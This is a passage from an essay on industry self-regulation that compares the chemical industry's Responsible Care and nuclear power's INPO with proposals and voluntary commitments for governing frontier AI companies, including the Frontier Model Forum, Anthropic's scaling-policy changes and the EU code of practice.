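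Large, well-known and specialised chemical firms were more likely to join, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted heavily for their size and branch of the industry were also more likely to join. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, though these firms also had the most to learn from other members.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, but few firms had done either, so this was a weak test. King and Lenox were confident that Responsible Care had not made members improve faster, but more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

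Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have affected firms outside it more than its members, perhaps because campaigners and officials focused on companies that had not joined.

### Comparing firms that chose to join

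Members and non-members may have differed from the start. A simple comparison would make Responsible Care look worse than it was if the firms that joined were those that found pollution hard to cut, and better if firms joined because they were already planning to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised King and Lenox for not resolving this problem and for using unreliable data on changes in output. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the ratio of its new output to its old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

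Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with self-selection by using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins Responsible Care but have no other influence on the outcome. When a company joins, all its plants join. Suppose Dow Chemical joins partly because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then joins too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Researchers can compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join. The method fails if cleaner techniques developed at the New Jersey plant spread to the Louisiana plant. As a check, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other instruments, including whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began.

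The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference amounted to nearly four years of the usual decline. Members' pollution may still have fallen, but by less than it would have outside the programme.

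The same economists reached a very different result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they examined 2,963 plants over the same years. This time their instrument was the regulatory pressure on firms over pollution, which they argued would affect whether a firm joined but not accidents at its plants. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent, which implies a fall from about 4.3 accidents to 1.3.

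The size of this effect is uncertain. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, they found only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, but the instrument could also bias the estimate if firms under pressure over pollution improved their maintenance at the same time. Both methods suggest fewer accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

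Responsible Care may have done better on accidents because they harm the company itself. An explosion can kill employees, destroy equipment and stop production, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. This fits Braithwaite's expectation that voluntary programmes would stop violations that cost the company money. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that safety measures are in every facility's own interest.

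The safety benefit may not have lasted. Using a similar model for 1995 to 2010, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They thought the programme might have helped only early adopters, or that other firms might have caught up. Federal rules on process safety, introduced in 1992, also applied to firms outside the programme.

### Outside certification from 2005

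The association responded to criticism by requiring members, from 2005, to have outside auditors certify their management practices. Members had to complete the first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. The requirement seemed to solve the problem of companies assessing themselves.

Two studies tested certification by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005, so a fall in accidents that was equal in both groups would not count as an effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants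 over the same years and found no discernible average effect on emissions. These results do not rule out a modest benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare and therefore hard to measure precisely.

A likely explanation is that the auditors certified management practices. A company can have a sound procedure for setting environmental targets and still set easy ones. However, Li and colleagues cite two studies in which facilities certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their performance. Facilities generally choose that certificate individually, so it can distinguish them from their competitors. A certificate that every member of an association must hold is less useful for distinguishing a facility.

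### Which conditions made the difference?

Companies in each industry had a shared reputation to protect, which helps explain why the schemes began but cannot explain why INPO appears to have achieved more. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry formed its new self-regulatory body. This benefited the companies, but it does not prove that their plants had become cleaner. King and Lenox observed that overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, whereas pollution hurts chemical companies mainly through public opinion, which a trade association can also improve with publicity.

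The small number of nuclear companies probably helped, since 26 chief executives can meet in one room and know each other's records. Nuclear utilities also faced less competition than chemical firms because of government regulation, so they could share staff and techniques without strengthening a rival. Two cases are too few to show how much each advantage mattered.

Information about performance helps self-regulation only if somebody acts on it. Chemical plants' emissions were public throughout, yet members of Responsible Care did no better than other firms. INPO's inspectors examined nuclear plants directly, and their grades went to people who could replace managers or raise insurance premiums.

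King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". The pollution results support this conclusion, but the accident results suggest that firms can sometimes improve without sanctions, at least for a while, when the improvement also benefits them.

A coal ash spill in Tennessee is part of the case for a government backstop. Electric utilities, the same kind of company that submits to INPO, also produce toxic coal ash. According to the National Commission, they resisted regulation of the ash and offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Regulation might not have prevented the spill, but no agency was ready to step in if the voluntary plan fell short.

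Chemical companies were subject to federal law too, so a regulator alone is not enough to make self-regulation work. The NRC had its own inspectors and could close an individual plant. Offshore oil regulators depended much more on the industry. The Interior Department had adopted many standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the National Commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". When BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, killing 11 workers, there were no meaningful federal rules on how to cement a deepwater well or test the cement.

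## How writers on AI governance have used the theory, 2019 to 2026

Writers on AI governance took up the problem of free riding in 2019, when Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. Testing takes time, and a company that tests for longer may lose customers to one that releases first. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, cited Gunningham and Rees, but their method was closer to that of the economists Gunningham and Rees had criticised. They mostly treated companies as driven only by profit, which they thought unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

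They named five factors that make cooperation more likely. The earlier example of ten firms with a shared reputation helps to explain them:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to do their part.
- **Shared upside:** all gain a lot if all cooperate. In the example, each firm gains 6.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't. In the example it loses 3.
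- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by holding back while the others cooperate. In the example it gains 9 instead of 6.
- **Shared downside:** all lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

Some of these factors depend on others. Trust makes no difference in the basic example, because a firm that fully trusts the other nine still prefers to free-ride. It matters once free-riding no longer benefits the firm, as in the assurance problem.

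Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies: correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet higher standards. None of these strategies creates an association with power over its members. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that later entrants sometimes do better, in which case companies have less reason to rush.

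Gillian Hadfield developed a scheme with Jack Clark, who is now at the AI company Anthropic, and they released versions of it in December 2019 and 2023. The published article, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026), argues that governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI. It also argues that leaving the rules to industry standard-setters creates a different problem, because people who answer to voters should decide how much risk to accept.

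Under their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars, and licenses private firms to regulate in ways that achieve them. Companies that make or use AI must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete, which should encourage them to invent better methods, such as software that samples a bank's transactions. This is regulation in Black's broad sense, but not self-regulation, because the regulators are independent of the industry.

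A government would need to judge a regulator of powerful AI models before a catastrophe happened, so it couldn't rely on counting harms as it can with car accidents. It would need other tests, and designing them takes the expertise that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack. Their scheme also depends on strict government audits, because companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that the scheme would work everywhere.

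### Nuclear power as a model

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety and helps its members share information about risks, but it cannot sanction them.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons that the Forum could use, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, and turned them into five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. Their main conclusion was that voluntary schemes can apply companies' expertise and money to new risks without overburdening the companies. But they chose two industries in which consortia had already helped to improve safety, so their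 cases can show how a consortium succeeds but not how often consortia fail. The chemical industry's record on pollution is less encouraging.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a relatively new category of articles that take lessons on risk management from nuclear power and similar industries. One of the most detailed, Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), argues that AI developers are in the same position as nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, since a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

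Trout described another danger, which exists even if every developer means well. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The threat of a fine may do little to prevent it, because the developer who makes the mistake doesn't expect to cause any harm. Developers need to share what they know and have some way of stopping one another.

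From 1975 American law required every nuclear operator to contribute after a major accident at any plant, but the operators created INPO and their mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island, so sharing the cost of accidents was not enough by itself to make them build such a system. Before the accident they had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer. Trout took this as a sign that mutuals, which the policyholders own, are better at solving collective problems. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the mutual also had the advantage of starting when the whole industry was frightened.

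Trout proposed that governments require a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expected that some might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a steep price, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover collectively if they did not.

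The mutual would then become the industry's self-regulatory body. Trout called the Forum a possible "germ" of an INPO but thought it had a very long way to go. Trout also cited Gunningham and Rees on the need for a lasting threat of stricter regulation, but did not compare insurance in depth with direct state regulation.

### A statutory body for AI companies

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), the Harvard law student Mark Thomas proposed giving the Forum legal powers. He called for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-run body that can bind its members under a government agency's supervision.

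His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the American securities dealers' association whose inspections Braithwaite had counted. Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade, and more than 3,000 do. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of its directors must come from outside the industry. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions first need public comment and approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts.

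For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and make membership in the Forum compulsory for companies above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power, revenue or research spending. The Forum would write rules on catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. These rules might set a minimum testing period or require companies to spend a certain share of revenue on safety.

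In Thomas's example, the developer of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to submit the results of further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model without submitting them, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine. In extreme cases, the Forum could bar a company from operating. The agency would have the final say over rules and punishments, partly because the American constitution limits the delegation of government power to private bodies. The agency might also be able to go to court if the Forum failed to act.

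Black would call this mandated self-regulation. Compulsory membership deals with free riding, since a company could not leave the way an association of small Australian chemical producers left Responsible Care. Testing before release also fits the exception to gradual escalation that Gunningham and Sinclair made for catastrophic harm.

The small number of companies makes the design harder. An AI body might have a dozen members, all politically influential, and Thomas would give each a seat on the board alongside independent directors. With 12 company directors, the board would need 13 independent ones to have an independent majority like FINRA's, but Thomas did not specify a number. He relied on independent directors, protection for whistle-blowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also argued that an agency can watch a dozen companies much more closely than 3,000.

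INPO's experience with 26 chief executives supports the idea that small groups cooperate more easily. But a small group can also cooperate to keep the rules weak, and the oil industry's standards before the Deepwater Horizon disaster show that an expert body may set low standards. Thomas, who also posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Mark, acknowledged there that many details of its governance were still unspecified.

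### Rival schemes

Thomas argued that the alternatives start to look like a self-regulatory organization once their designers work out the details. In a regulatory market, the government would have to run its own technical tests to check whether private regulators were doing their job, so two sets of experts would do the same work. He also doubted that insurers could cover a true catastrophe. He noted that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft.

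The policy writer Dean Ball proposed another alternative in 2025, opt-in private governance. Companies that join a government-certified private body receive some protection from lawsuits. If one member's failure leads the government to withdraw the body's certificate, every member loses the protection, so members have a reason to police each other. Thomas objected that this pressure would be weak in bodies with few members.

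California's SB 813, which was still pending when Thomas wrote in April 2026, would set up a commission to license independent verification organisations. AI companies that passed their checks would receive some protection from liability. Thomas objected that AI companies could avoid the scheme altogether, and that the commission would lack their knowledge because they would have no direct role in setting the standards. Trout doubted the bill because insurers already cover ordinary AI failures, which makes it harder to argue that the market needs this kind of help.

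Supporters of these schemes can reply that an SRO is a monopoly. If it becomes slow or too friendly to its members, there is no alternative to turn to, whereas governments can at least compare competing regulators. Competition is central to Hadfield and Clark's case, and so is their objection to letting industry make choices that belong to the public. A supervising agency with the final say reduces industry's control over those choices, but companies would still write the first draft of the rules.

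In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act already relies too heavily on industry, a criticism that can be used to support more direct regulation. Most members of the body that writes the Act's technical standards are companies, and academics and campaign groups often lack the money to take part. Developers also decide which risk category many of their own systems belong to. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent. However, more direct regulation would need public bodies with deep technical expertise, which Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge governments struggle to provide.

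### What companies have promised, and what they disclose

Most safety measures at AI companies are unilateral promises, or voluntarism. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others were publishing their own safety frameworks by the time of an international AI summit in early 2025. Companies had also made promises to governments. At the White House's request, 15 companies agreed to eight commitments in 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing, security and public reporting, and there were no penalties for breaking them.

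Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if a company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

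The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results, but only the 17 per cent figure fits the individual scores the paper describes.

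These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may guard its models well and have good reasons not to publish the details. Some high scores also mean little, because several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images though none of their models produced either.

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. This does not show that the Forum improved their behaviour, because the members include the leading developers, which had more to report, and four of them founded the Forum in the same month that they made the commitments. Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies before and after joining, so their study cannot separate the effect of membership from existing differences between members and other companies. Research on Responsible Care had the same problem.

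### Anthropic's change of policy

Thomas's main evidence that competition undermines voluntary promises is a change Anthropic made to its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Thomas quotes the company as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* attributes to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

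Anthropic's own documents only partly support Thomas's claim that competition left the company "no choice". In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, but it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest security measures.

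In the policy, Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the highest level of capability can contain catastrophic risks, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can. A firm facing an assurance problem would behave this way. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition is met. INPO's inspections gave nuclear companies that kind of information about one another, but AI companies have no equivalent.

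Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change and published on the day of the announcement, anticipated such complaints. As the post points out, the company had always reserved the right to revise its promises if competitors did not keep to similar ones, and this freedom to revise is the main weakness of voluntarism.

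Anthropic now also sets public goals and grades its own progress towards them, much as chemical companies chose their own goals and judged the results under Responsible Care. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it met, ahead of schedule, a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company has promised outside reviews of the risk reports for its most capable models, but it selects the reviewers, subject to approval by a trust that helps oversee it.

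On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further than its conditional promises required. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's voluntary steps and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause shows that a leading company can hold back on its own, at least for a while, but no outside body can make Anthropic continue it or make its competitors do the same.

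### The European code and government backstops

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to co-regulation. More than a thousand people and organisations took part in the nine-month process that led to its publication in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the process, though critics said large American developers had privileged access. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign but still has to obey the AI Act, because the code is a voluntary guide to complying with the law.

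Gardhouse and colleagues call this arrangement industry self-regulation, but no industry association enforces the code. The arrangement more closely resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because each developer writes its own safety framework, chooses measures it considers "appropriate", and sends the framework to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. But under Braithwaite's proposal, the regulatory agency would have had to approve each company's rules, whereas the AI Act generally lets companies put products on the market without prior approval.

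The EU has a real government backstop. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, if necessary by restricting a model's availability in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has yet to show how firmly it will use these powers. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

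The United States has no comparable federal law. California and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says that companies' voluntary frameworks helped shape those laws. Thomas noted in April 2026 that there had been a few concrete proposals to create a federal AI regulator, but none had become law by early December. For now, the threat of federal legislation resembles the one behind the American climate agreements of the 1990s, in that companies know Congress may act but no law defines what failure would make it do so.
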